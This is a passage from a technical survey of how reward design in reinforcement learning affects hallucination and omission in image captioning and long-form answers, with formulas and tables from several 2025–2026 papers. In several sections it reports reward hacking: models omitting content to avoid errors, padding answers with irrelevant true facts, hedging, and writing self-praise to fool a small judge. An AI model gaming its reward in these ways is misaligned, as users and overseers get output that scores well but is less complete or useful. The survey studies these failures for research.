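| VeriFY | 50.0 | 13.7 | 8.3 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 36.3 | 82.0 |

Self-consistency had clearly the lowest hallucination rate, but it declined 83% of the questions, about half of which the original model had answered correctly. It ranked last of the three methods on the other two scores, and its net score was slightly worse than the original model's. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that the smallest models can't reliably judge whether their own answers agree. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, self-consistency had an F1 of 90.4, close to VeriFY's best of 91.2.

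Hallucination F1 suits comparisons between methods applied to the same model, as Altinisik and colleagues intended. It can't rank unrelated models, because recall depends on what the original model knew. A model that originally knew only 10 answers in 100 scores 90% if it now gives 9 of them, with one error and one unnecessary refusal. The original model may also have guessed some answers correctly, and these count as knowledge.

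The paper gives no F1 for the original models, but suggests that one could assume all their refusals were justified, which would make their recall 100%. On that assumption, the original Llama-3.1-8B has an F1 of about 91.5%, slightly above all the methods in the comparison, including VeriFY at 91.0%. VeriFY cut the model's wrong answers from 14.8% to 9.7% of the questions, but also reduced its correct answers by 4.1 percentage points.

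The reason is how little the measure penalizes errors. The formula simplifies to:

Hallucination F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + unnecessary refusals)

In F1, a wrong answer counts the same as an unnecessary refusal. As with F1@K, answering raises the expected score whenever the model's confidence is more than half its current score. At an F1 of 90%, the confidence threshold for answering is 45%, compared with 50% under AA-Omniscience's net score and 75% under a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer.

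## Training models to describe images

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score called the reward. If the reward counts only errors, the model can raise it by saying less. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained InstructBLIP, an older open model, rewarding it only for a low CHAIR rate. Its object recall fell from 71.3% to 20.6%, so its captions left out about four of every five objects. With a reward similar to F1, recall was 70.2% and precision was 93.2%.

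That experiment covered only objects. FeedQuill (2025) and ClaimDiff-RL (2026) extend the idea to all kinds of claims, including colors, positions, counts and text in the image.

### How DCScore counts errors and omissions

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, introduced a score called DCScore together with FeedQuill, their training method. DCScore compares a caption with both the image and a detailed reference caption written by people. GPT-4o does most of the work, in three steps:

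1. **Decomposition.** It splits the caption into claims. "A red kettle stands on the stove" becomes four: there is a kettle, it is red, there is a stove, and the kettle stands on it. Human experts split the reference caption in the same way.
2. **Matching.** It looks for each of the caption's claims in the reference.
3. **Verification.** It decides whether each claim is correct, using the image and the reference caption.

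Two formulas follow:

Precision = true claims / all claims in the caption

Recall = (matched claims + true unmatched claims) / (reference claims + true unmatched claims)

The recall formula counts a true claim missing from the reference as if the reference had included it, so a model gets credit for correct details that the human writer left out.

Suppose the reference contains 20 claims and two models caption the image:

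| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 25 |
| True claims | 9 | 20 |
| Matched claims, all true | 7 | 15 |
| Precision | 9/10 = 0.90 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Recall | (7 + 2)/(20 + 2) = 0.41 | (15 + 5)/(20 + 5) = 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Caption B wins easily, although 20% of its claims are wrong, compared with 10% for caption A.

Because DCScore credits true claims that aren't in the reference, padding could raise a caption's score, much as obvious claims raise FActScore. For example, a caption with 20 true claims that missed everything the human writer mentioned would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 20/40, or 0.5. Its F1 would be 0.67, higher than caption A's.

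The final DCScore is the average of two F1 scores. One covers all claims, and the other covers only claims that directly describe the image, so it excludes remarks such as "the scene feels festive".

### Agreement with human ratings

Ye and colleagues had annotators rate 500 captions from different models. DCScore's correlation with the ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the best of the 13 other measures and 0.05 for CIDEr. A correlation of 0.66 still accounts for only about 44% of the variation in the ratings. The published text also has an "X" where the number of annotators should be.

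Faithscore, which measures only the share of correct statements, had a correlation of 0.19 with human ratings. That suggests people care about more than precision when they rate detailed captions, although Faithscore and DCScore also differ in other ways. DCScore's correlation fell to 0.62 when it gave no credit for true claims missing from the reference.

The quality of the reference matters more. The correlation was 0.55 with short COCO-style captions as references and 0.65 with detailed captions by GPT-4o, almost as high as with human ones. GPT-4o's captions are therefore useful for training, where researchers need far more references than people can write.

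DeCapBench, the benchmark built on DCScore, has 400 images with detailed human captions. Its ranking of 13 models correlated at 0.90 with a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of image descriptions.

### What FeedQuill rewards

People corrected the errors in the training data for RLHF-V, but FeedQuill uses models instead. The model being trained writes several captions for an image, a language model splits them into claims, and several open vision-language models judge whether each claim is correct.

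Ye and colleagues used the results to build two sets of caption pairs. In one set, the better caption is the one with the larger share of correct claims. In the other, it is the one with more claims, whether or not they are true. They trained a separate reward model on each set to predict which captions would win, then combined the two outputs:

Reward = accuracy score + 0.5 × richness score

The richness score is a crude proxy for completeness. It doesn't use a reference, and it counts false claims as much as true ones, so the accuracy score is needed to discourage false claims.

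To see what each part contributes, the researchers trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with one score or both. The table shows the results on DeCapBench:

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Accuracy only | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Richness only | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Rewarding accuracy alone barely helped, and rewarding the number of claims alone more than halved the smaller model's score. Rewarding both raised it by 10 points, probably because a model then gains little from leaving out details, which reduces the number of claims, or from inventing them, which reduces accuracy.

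The table gives only the combined score, so it doesn't show whether the model trained on accuracy alone became more precise and less complete, or hardly changed. But Ye and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on preference data from other projects:

| Training data | Response-level rate | Object-level rate | DeCapBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8% | 25.3% | 24.5 |
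| POVID | 31.8% | 5.4% | 23.5 |
| CSR | 15.7% | 7.9% | 23.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.5% | 4.3% | 28.2 |
| FeedQuill | 5.1% | 2.6% | 34.5 |

CSR cut the response-level hallucination rate by two thirds, but its DeCapBench score fell slightly. POVID shows the same pattern. Omissions could plausibly explain this, since DeCapBench penalizes them and the two hallucination rates don't. FeedQuill had the lowest hallucination rates and the highest DeCapBench score, so its richness reward doesn't seem to have led the model to invent more objects.

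The paper labels both hallucination rates CHAIR, but the original model's object-level rate of 25.3% is well above the 14–16% usual on CHAIR and almost identical to the same model's Object HalBench result in Han and colleagues' work. The rates are therefore best compared only within this table.

FeedQuill's training signal and DCScore both use models to split captions into claims and check them, which could give FeedQuill an advantage on DeCapBench. But FeedQuill also improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on tests that work differently, such as a visual conversation benchmark, where the score rose from 65.3 to 76.0.

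### ClaimDiff-RL's list of differences

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward that measures omissions more directly than a count of claims does. The researchers started with Qwen3-VL, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate captions by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 images. The model wrote eight captions for each image, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

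The judge, which is also Gemini 3 Pro Preview, receives the image, the model's caption and a reference caption Gemini wrote earlier. It lists the differences between the captions and checks each one against the image. For example, if one caption calls an awning green and the other calls it blue, the judge checks the awning's color in the image and assigns the error to whichever caption is wrong. It can also find that both captions are wrong or that both are right.

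The judge uses the reference to decide where to look in the image, but determines what is correct from the image itself. This avoids penalizing the model for contradicting a mistake in the reference or for mentioning something the reference leaves out.

Each error also gets one of three levels of severity. By default, a false claim has a weight of 1.6, an omission or incomplete detail 1.25, and a flaw of style 1. The researchers tested two ways to turn the weighted errors into a reward:

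Relative reward = 0.5 − 0.5 × (model's errors − reference's errors) / (largest weight × number of differences)

Actor-only reward = 1 − model's errors / (largest weight × number of differences)

The "actor" is the model being trained. Under the relative reward, it scores above 0.5 if its caption has fewer or less serious errors than the reference. The actor-only reward ignores the reference's errors. If the judge finds no differences, a neutral reward replaces both formulas, because otherwise a short, vague caption could get the maximum score just by containing nothing to dispute.

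Suppose the judge lists four differences. The model gets the awning's color wrong and omits a menu board, so its weighted errors are 1.6 + 1.25 = 2.85. The reference omits two details that the model describes correctly, so its errors are 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The largest weight times the number of differences is 1.6 × 4 = 6.4. The table shows the rewards for this caption and for three variations:

| Caption | Relative reward | Actor-only reward |
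|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Says nothing about the awning's color | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Adds a correct detail that the reference omits | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Drops the two correct details that the reference omits | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Both rewards favor correct extra detail. The actor-only reward does so because each correct addition creates another difference without adding to the model's errors.

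The two rewards differ in how sure a model should be before it adds a detail that the reference lacks. Under the relative reward, a model on par with the reference gains on average by adding a detail that is more than 56% likely to be correct. Under the actor-only reward, the likelihood must exceed the caption's current reward, so a model with a reward of 0.8 should be more than 80% sure. This higher threshold makes a good model more cautious, which matches the results. Training with the relative reward produced the longest captions and few omissions, while the actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations with only a small rise in omissions.

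### What happened with a single overall score

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with a simpler reward, in which Gemini gave the caption a single score from 0 to 10. They gave Gemini the reference caption in one version and only the image in the other.

Hallucinations fell quickly under both versions, but the captions also became much shorter and omitted more facts, especially when Gemini had no reference. The reward rose fast, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

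The loss also appeared on Capability, a public benchmark that calculates an F1 for several kinds of detail:

| Training | Average F1 | F1 for number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Overall score, without reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| ClaimDiff-RL, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| ClaimDiff-RL, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 |

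Counts are easy to get wrong and easy to leave out, so it makes sense that they suffered most when the model became cautious.

The way the judge reports its verdict may not explain the whole gap. Gemini's instructions for the overall score were to penalize hallucination more than omission, but they didn't specify by how much. ClaimDiff-RL uses a similar order of priority with fixed weights. Training with a judge that gave omissions almost no weight would produce short captions however the judge reported its verdict. But with a list, researchers can see this happening and change the weights.

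### Changing the price of an error

The researchers then varied the severity weights in the relative reward and measured the results on 160 images with human-written captions. The table shows the average number of hallucinations and missing facts per caption:

| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Hallucinations | Missing facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 2.67 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 (default) | 1.60 | 0.76 | 2.36 |
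| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 2.24 |

Heavier penalties for false claims reduced hallucinations and increased omissions, so researchers can choose a balance by changing the weights.

The formulas help explain the first row. If the reference mentions a detail and the model isn't sure about it, the model can leave it out and take the omission penalty, or guess and risk the penalty for a false claim. With equal weights, a wrong guess is penalized no more than an omission, so guessing is never worse than leaving the detail out. With the default weights, guessing is the better choice if the model is more than about 22% sure, and with the strongest weights the threshold is 25%. (These figures ignore the small effect of a correct guess on the number of differences.) By this measure, all three settings still encourage guessing. Raising the threshold to 50% would require penalizing false claims twice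 as heavily as omissions.

The differences between equal and default weights are probably not due to chance. If errors were spread randomly over the images, chance could produce differences between two settings of up to about 0.3 hallucinations or 0.2 missing facts per caption, and both differences are larger than that. Between default and stronger weights, the difference in hallucinations is close to that margin and the difference in missing facts is within it.

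The total counts a missing fact and a false one as equally bad, so the setting with the lowest total isn't necessarily the best. The researchers chose the default partly because of a separate test on 3,000 images, which compared the model's captions with Gemini's. The default had the smallest gap, with 0.52 more errors per caption than Gemini, compared with 0.92 more for equal weights and 0.86 more for the strongest.

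### How reliable the judge is

People wrote the reference captions for the 160 images, but Gemini counted the errors. Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and agreed with 87% of them. Since they reviewed only the errors Gemini reported, the check provides little information about the errors Gemini missed.

A comparison with another judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, partly addresses this. Both judges counted the errors in the same 480 captions, 160 from each of three models. The rank correlation between their counts was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts. Omissions were harder to judge than hallucinations, as they were in clinical notes.

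Both correlations are low enough that the count for any single caption is unreliable. Averages over many captions are more reliable, as long as the judge isn't biased toward one model.

Gemini wrote the captions that the model first learned to imitate, wrote the references for reinforcement learning, assigned the rewards, and counted the errors in the final test. A model trained this way could learn to make mistakes that Gemini doesn't notice. Gemini's agreement with GPT-5.2 on hallucinations was lower for the two models trained with ClaimDiff-RL, at about 0.45, than for the model before reinforcement learning, at 0.65. According to the paper, this is because the remaining errors are subtler and harder to judge. The data fit either explanation, and human counts of the errors in the same captions would help to decide between them.

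The reference also affects how many errors a judge finds. The researchers had Gemini examine the same captions with and without the human-written reference:

| | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per caption | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| Missing facts per caption | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Captions with a hallucination, of 160 | 111 | 77 |

Without a reference, Gemini reported 36% fewer hallucinations and 45% fewer omissions. Some of the extra errors it reported with a reference could be false alarms prompted by the reference. But the two judges also agreed less without one, with correlations of 0.38 for hallucinations and 0.28 for omissions, which suggests that Gemini was missing real errors. Hallucination rates from a judge that sees only the image are therefore probably too low.

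### Penalties for hedging

A model can also avoid errors by making vague claims that are hard to call false, such as "The awning might be green or blue." The instructions for the reward required Gemini to treat such a phrase as an error if the image clearly shows the color, and to accept it if the image is ambiguous.

The researchers added a penalty that doesn't depend on Gemini. A program counts phrases such as "possibly", "appears" and "hard to tell", allows one for every 90 words, and reduces the reward for the rest:

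Final reward = reward × e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

A 270-word caption can contain three hedges without penalty. With five, it keeps 82% of its reward, and with eight, 61%.

The penalty cut hedging from 1.75 to 0.89 phrases per 100 words. Hallucinations per caption changed little, from 1.60 to 1.52, as did missing facts, from 0.76 to 0.80. In the test on 3,000 images, the gap to Gemini's captions grew from 0.52 to 0.68 errors, so more decisive wording may have made the captions slightly worse.

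This program doesn't look at the image, so it also penalizes a model for justified uncertainty, for instance about a blurred sign. Its list of hedging words includes "about" and "around", so it counts "four people around a table" as a hedge unless it makes an exception. Yona and colleagues want models to hedge when their confidence is low. A penalty based on the number of hedges can't distinguish such hedging from evasion, although the free allowance permits some of it.

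### Other caption rewards of 2026

Several other projects reward accuracy and completeness together. *CCCaption* (2026) rewards the share of facts in the image that the caption covers and the share of claims in the caption that the image supports. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies precision and recall to video and gives an empty caption a precision of zero. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) adds separate terms for hallucinations in the middle of a caption, the content of its ending, and its length.

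Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, provide the clearest test of what each part does. Their judge compares the caption with a reference, checks the differences against the image, and gives separate scores for correctness, completeness and writing. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with the full reward and with one part removed. Precision and recall come from DeCapBench, and factuality from another benchmark, CapMAS:

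| Reward | Precision | Recall | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.7 | 55.6 | 76.3 |
| Full reward | 87.8 | 58.8 | 81.5 |
| Without completeness | 87.9 | 55.3 | 81.0 |
| Without correctness | 87.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 |

Without the completeness score, the model became more precise but covered no more than it had before training. Recall didn't collapse as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. Without the correctness score, factuality on CapMAS did not improve, but precision on DeCapBench kept most of its gain. A researcher who used only DeCapBench would conclude that the correctness score hardly mattered.

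Lu and colleagues use a judge that detects a false claim only if the reference covers the same detail, and they model this coverage as a random draw. If an image has 100 details that a caption could mention and the reference covers 20 of them, the chance that the judge misses all three of a caption's false claims is (80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98), or 51%. The judge would catch more errors if the references were more detailed.

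People also compared the best VCap model with four larger ones on 500 images. VCap's captions averaged 8.3 confirmed omissions and 1.0 confirmed false claims, compared with 16.0 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4. But VCap's captions were also much longer, averaging 1,511 words to GPT-5.4's 372. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro averaged 8.6 omissions and 0.9 false claims in captions of 497 words. The method probably favored the longest captions, because each model's captions served as references for the others. VCap was checked for omissions only against much shorter captions, whereas any detail it included could count as an omission for a model that left it out.

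Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) try to solve several problems in *BalCapRL*, including length. They argue that correctness and completeness are not enough, because a caption can do well on both and still be repetitive or hard to read. Their precision score counts a claim only if it is true and refers to something a person could point to in the image, which excludes filler such as praise for the composition. A third score rewards clear and fluent writing, but drops to zero if the caption is much shorter or longer than the reference.

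*BalCapRL* also tested CapRL, an earlier model whose reward depended on how well another model could answer questions about an image from its caption alone. CapRL's captions averaged 403 words, up from 131 for the original model. Its DCScore was higher, at 48.6 compared with 43.3, but it did worse than the original in a test where a judge chooses between whole captions. *BalCapRL*'s own model of the same size scored 50.8 with captions averaging 175 words, and it did better than the original in that test.

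DCScores from different papers aren't comparable. GPT-4o scored 53.4 in the 2025 paper that introduced FeedQuill but 45.8 in *BalCapRL*. GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.1 to 66.5 in Lu and colleagues' tests but lost 66.5 to 67.8 in *BalCapRL*. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *BalCapRL* reports a score of 36.6 with its new method and 34.5 with FeedQuill. The FeedQuill score matches the one in the 2025 paper, where the original model scored higher than it did in *BalCapRL*, so the new method's lead could be larger than it looks.

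*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) replaces general scores with a checklist for each image. Five models caption the image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro looks for details that at least three of them mention and the model being trained got wrong or left out. It turns each detail into a pass/fail criterion, such as whether the caption gives the words written on a cake. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how serious the failure is, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the caption passes.

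Huang and colleagues also tried an overall score from 0 to 10, but it failed differently than in *ClaimDiff-RL*. Their smaller models learned to write self-praise, such as "It is absolutely clear and detailed," instead of describing the image. In one test, a judge preferred such a model's captions to the original model's only 7.8% of the time. The judge that scored captions in training was a small open model and may have been easier to fool than Gemini.

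A model with 7 billion parameters trained with the checklist had the lowest penalty for hallucination in a blind ranking and matched a model with 72 billion on completeness. In another test, a separate model answered questions about images using captions of at most 100 words. It scored about 12% higher with the trained model's captions than with the original model's. The word limit makes this a useful test of completeness because the trained model can't improve its result by writing more.

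An inaccurate caption can pass a checklist if the criteria are too loose. Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, give the example of a web page that shows cars in four columns. A caption that says there are two columns passes because the criterion asks only whether it mentions a grid of cars. They train a single model to write captions, criteria and verdicts, so that all three stay consistent, and base new criteria on the captions it currently produces. In pairwise comparisons on five benchmarks, their captions won 72.8% of the time on average, 2.9 percentage points more than RubiCap's.

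The value of completeness also depends on what the captions are for. *CAPEval* (2026) compared captions from three InternVL3.5 models as training data for other models. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had the broadest coverage but made the most errors. Its captions still produced the best results when used to train models to understand images.

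## Training models to write long answers

A model trained with rewards to write long text can avoid errors by leaving things out, just as a captioning model can. It can also fill its answer with true statements about something else, which the image mostly prevents in captioning.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta that first appeared in August 2025, designed a reward to prevent both. If an answer makes T verifiable claims and F of them are supported, then:

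Reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F and T come from VeriScore, which checks claims against Google search results. The researchers choose the weights λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

### What each term prevents

The first term is close to precision and discourages false claims. Adding 1 to T avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. It also has the same effect as adding one false claim to every answer, which penalizes very short answers most. An answer whose only claim is correct earns 0.50 on this term, while an answer with ten claims, all correct, earns 0.91.

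The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The tenth supported claim adds 0.095 × λ and the fiftieth only 0.020 × λ.

The third term keeps the answer relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. The first two terms give such an answer a high score. For the third term, the original model compares the new answer with one of its own and picks the better one.

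The table shows how λ changes the balance between a short, precise answer and a longer, less precise one, using natural logarithms and leaving out the third term:

| Answer | F / (T + 1) | log(1 + F) | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Reward at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 claims supported | 0.818 | 2.303 | 0.841 | 1.048 |
| 30 of 40 claims supported | 0.732 | 3.434 | 0.766 | 1.075 |

The rewards are equal when λ = (0.818 − 0.732) / (3.434 − 2.303), or about 0.076. The long answer gets the higher reward only when λ is above that value.

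The weight λ also determines how likely a new claim must be to be supported before adding it raises the expected reward. For the longer answer, that probability must exceed 73% with λ = 0, 72% with λ = 0.01 and 65% with λ = 0.1. A well-known fact about immigration law exceeds all three thresholds, so neither of the first two terms can stop the drift.

### Training and results

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A larger model wrote 7,000 fact-seeking prompts, using real chatbot conversations and LongFact questions as examples. Llama wrote ten answers with reasoning for each of 3,000 prompts and was trained to imitate the most precise one. The researchers used the other 4,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Running VeriScore's steps in parallel cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds, which made VeriScore practical to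 use as a reward.

The table gives averages over six sets of prompts, including LongFact and the FActScore biographies. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
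| Imitation, then preference pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Imitating the most precise answers made the model write less and make a quarter fewer supported claims. Training on pairs of more and less precise answers achieved almost as high a precision as reinforcement learning, but GPT-4o usually judged the original model's answers to be better.

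The extra detail appeared mostly in answers to the harder prompts. On LongFact, supported claims rose from 36.8 to 37.2. On Factory-Hard, a set of prompts chosen because models do badly on them, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2, but the win rate was 47.1%, the lowest of the six. A few thousand training prompts are unlikely to have taught the model many obscure facts, so some of the claims added on Factory-Hard may be easy background information.

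### Removing the detail or relevance term

The main model above has λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward doesn't include the detail term at all. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained versions with other weights:

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
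| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper warns that rewarding precision alone can make answers much shorter, but that didn't happen here. The model trained on precision alone made more supported claims than the original model. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, because it makes the first few claims worth adding even when they are uncertain.

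The version trained with only the precision and detail terms had the highest precision and produced 63% more supported claims than the original model, but it also had the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question, a problem those first two measures did not detect. Including the relevance term reduced precision only slightly and raised the win rate above 50%, though a strong detail term brought the win rate back below 50%.

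A model that answers from documents can also earn a faithfulness reward by copying sentences from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies models that do this. The copied sentences are almost certain to count as supported but may be less useful to the reader.

### Nothing for an answer with any error

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A judge model checks the whole answer against passages from the web and scores it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

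This could favor short answers, because adding a claim can never raise the reward and may eliminate it. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 77% of five-claim answers contain no errors, compared with only 8% of fifty-claim answers. If a model wrote equal numbers of each and training kept only the answers that earned a reward, 91% of the kept answers would be short.

The researchers respond by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior, and they stop training if its score on any of ten general benchmarks falls by more than 10%. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and tripling it prevented this. They also argue that partial credit can be gamed, because a model can raise its score slightly by changing its style.

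Their counts for biographies by the open model Qwen3-8B support them. Claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, while wrong claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. If the model had only deleted claims, about 99% of the deleted ones would have been wrong. Models are rarely that good at recognizing their own errors, so it may also have replaced some doubtful claims with safer ones. The counts don't show whether the 8.6 correct claims were as informative as the earlier 8.8.

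For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with VeriScore as a graded reward. The hallucination rate here is the share of claims that are wrong, averaged over two sets of prompts. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare answers to general requests.

| Reward | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, rated by a judge | 65.4% | 55.0 |
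| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward lowered hallucination slightly more than the VeriScore reward did and reduced general quality far less. However, the paper's description of the VeriScore reward mentions no relevance term. In the Meta experiments, rewarding precision alone also made answers less helpful, and adding a relevance term fixed that. The table therefore doesn't show that an all-or-nothing reward works better than a graded one that includes relevance.

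A yes-or-no score is also not enough by itself. Quality still fell when the researchers turned VeriScore into one by giving 1 to answers that scored above 0.5. It also fell when they kept the search for contradictions but used a graded score, because the model then added correct but less relevant statements.

### When correct claims disappear too

A similar reward had a greater downside in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. An answer earned 1 point only if every claim was supported, and it lost up to 0.2 for giving little information and up to 0.2 for faulty formatting. The researchers did not penalize the model for moving away from its original version.

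The table shows results before and after training on 100 prompts from each benchmark. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Model and benchmark | Precision | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.1% to 27.2% | 19.7 to 11.3 | 3.8 to 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 84.7% to 91.2% | 23.3 to 15.9 | 19.7 to 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 28.7% to 75.7% | 16.6 to 8.0 | 4.8 to 6.1 |
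| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 89.9% to 97.3% | 22.6 to 14.7 | 20.3 to 14.3 |

On LongFact, where the models already made few errors, they lost more than a quarter of their correct claims. The penalty for bare answers was probably too small to prevent this. An answer without errors earns 0.8 if it is bare and 1 if it is detailed. If the bare answer is certain to be correct, expanding it therefore raises the expected reward only when the longer answer is more than 80% likely to be free of errors. If each new claim is 95% likely to be correct, the model can add about four before the likelihood falls below 80%.

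Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. They rewarded answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's, but this barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down the original answers for their errors. Rewarding the number of claims directly made answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy. They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims, which made little difference.

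Much of the same team returned to the problem in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *From Refuse to Richness*, which rewards models for covering specific content. Two AI models wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each question, and a third merged them. The table compares five options, with the share of answers in which no sentence was unsupported, the coverage score for the checklist, and the number of factual sentences:

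| Reward | Qwen3-4B: supported / coverage / sentences | DeepSeek 8B: supported / coverage / sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21% / 46% / 16.0 | 21% / 36% / 19.4 |
| All or nothing | 41% / 33% / 11.7 | 51% / 16% / 8.6 |
| The same, plus detail and relevance | 31% / 42% / 19.9 | 50% / 22% / 8.9 |
| All or nothing, checklist and relevance | 27% / 50% / 24.9 | 38% / 46% / 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 10% / 55% / 36.0 | 15% / 53% / 34.5 |

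The all-or-nothing reward more than halved the DeepSeek model's coverage. Adding the detail and relevance terms from the Meta reward, each with a weight of 0.1, hardly helped that model. Going from 8 to 20 supported sentences adds only 0.08 to the reward, while one unsupported sentence lowers it by a full point. The Meta reward uses graded precision, so a single error lowers it much less.

The reward in the fourth row gave a weight of 0.5 to full support, 0.4 to the checklist and 0.1 to relevance, so an answer with one error can still earn credit for what it covers. With this reward, both models improved on both measures, though they gave fewer error-free answers than with the all-or-nothing reward.

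The last row shows that rewarding coverage alone works no better than rewarding accuracy alone. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this problem with a weighted harmonic mean of checklist coverage and precision, where precision counts only content that is both correct and necessary.

### Rewarding what the model already knows

A checklist written by stronger models may include facts that the trained model never learned, which could encourage it to guess. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from the Chinese company Baidu, builds the checklist from the model's own answers. The original model answers each question eight times, and a verifier checks the claims against Wikipedia. After duplicates and minor details are removed, the supported claims form a checklist of about 11 facts that the model can state.

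The reward combines three scores: the share of the checklist that the answer covers, the share of its statements about checklist facts that are correct, and a truthfulness score for all its claims. A small model trained on the earlier verdicts produces the truthfulness score, so reinforcement learning requires no searches.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall on LongFact uses a target of K = 64 supported claims.

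| Reward | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

The combined reward raised precision on LongFact by only two points, but the model made at least ten more supported claims per answer. Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision without lowering recall on LongFact. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the same reward cut recall from 66% to 37%. So whether a precision reward shortens answers can depend on the questions.

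The original model had no chatbot training, which makes the high win rates less impressive. But when the researchers started from the chatbot version, recall on LongFact rose from 41% to 69% and precision from 78.8% to 80.8%.

### Keeping only the reliable steps

Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, lets a model think about uncertain facts but discourages it from repeating them in the answer. The researchers use VeriScore to check each step of the model's reasoning, then label the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps. The model learns to imitate the whole sequence, including the labels, so it can later judge its own steps without a search. For smaller models, a second stage of training uses a larger model as a teacher.

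With the first stage alone, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8% and its recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. The second stage brought recall back up to 76.8% and lowered precision to 69.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B, both measures rose, precision from 62.9% to 70.4% and recall from 67.7% to 79.0%.

Qwen3-8B's answers also became 63% shorter, far more than the drop in recall suggests. Some of the lost text was probably errors and filler. But recall doesn't count supported claims beyond the target K, so a long answer can lose many correct facts without lowering the score.

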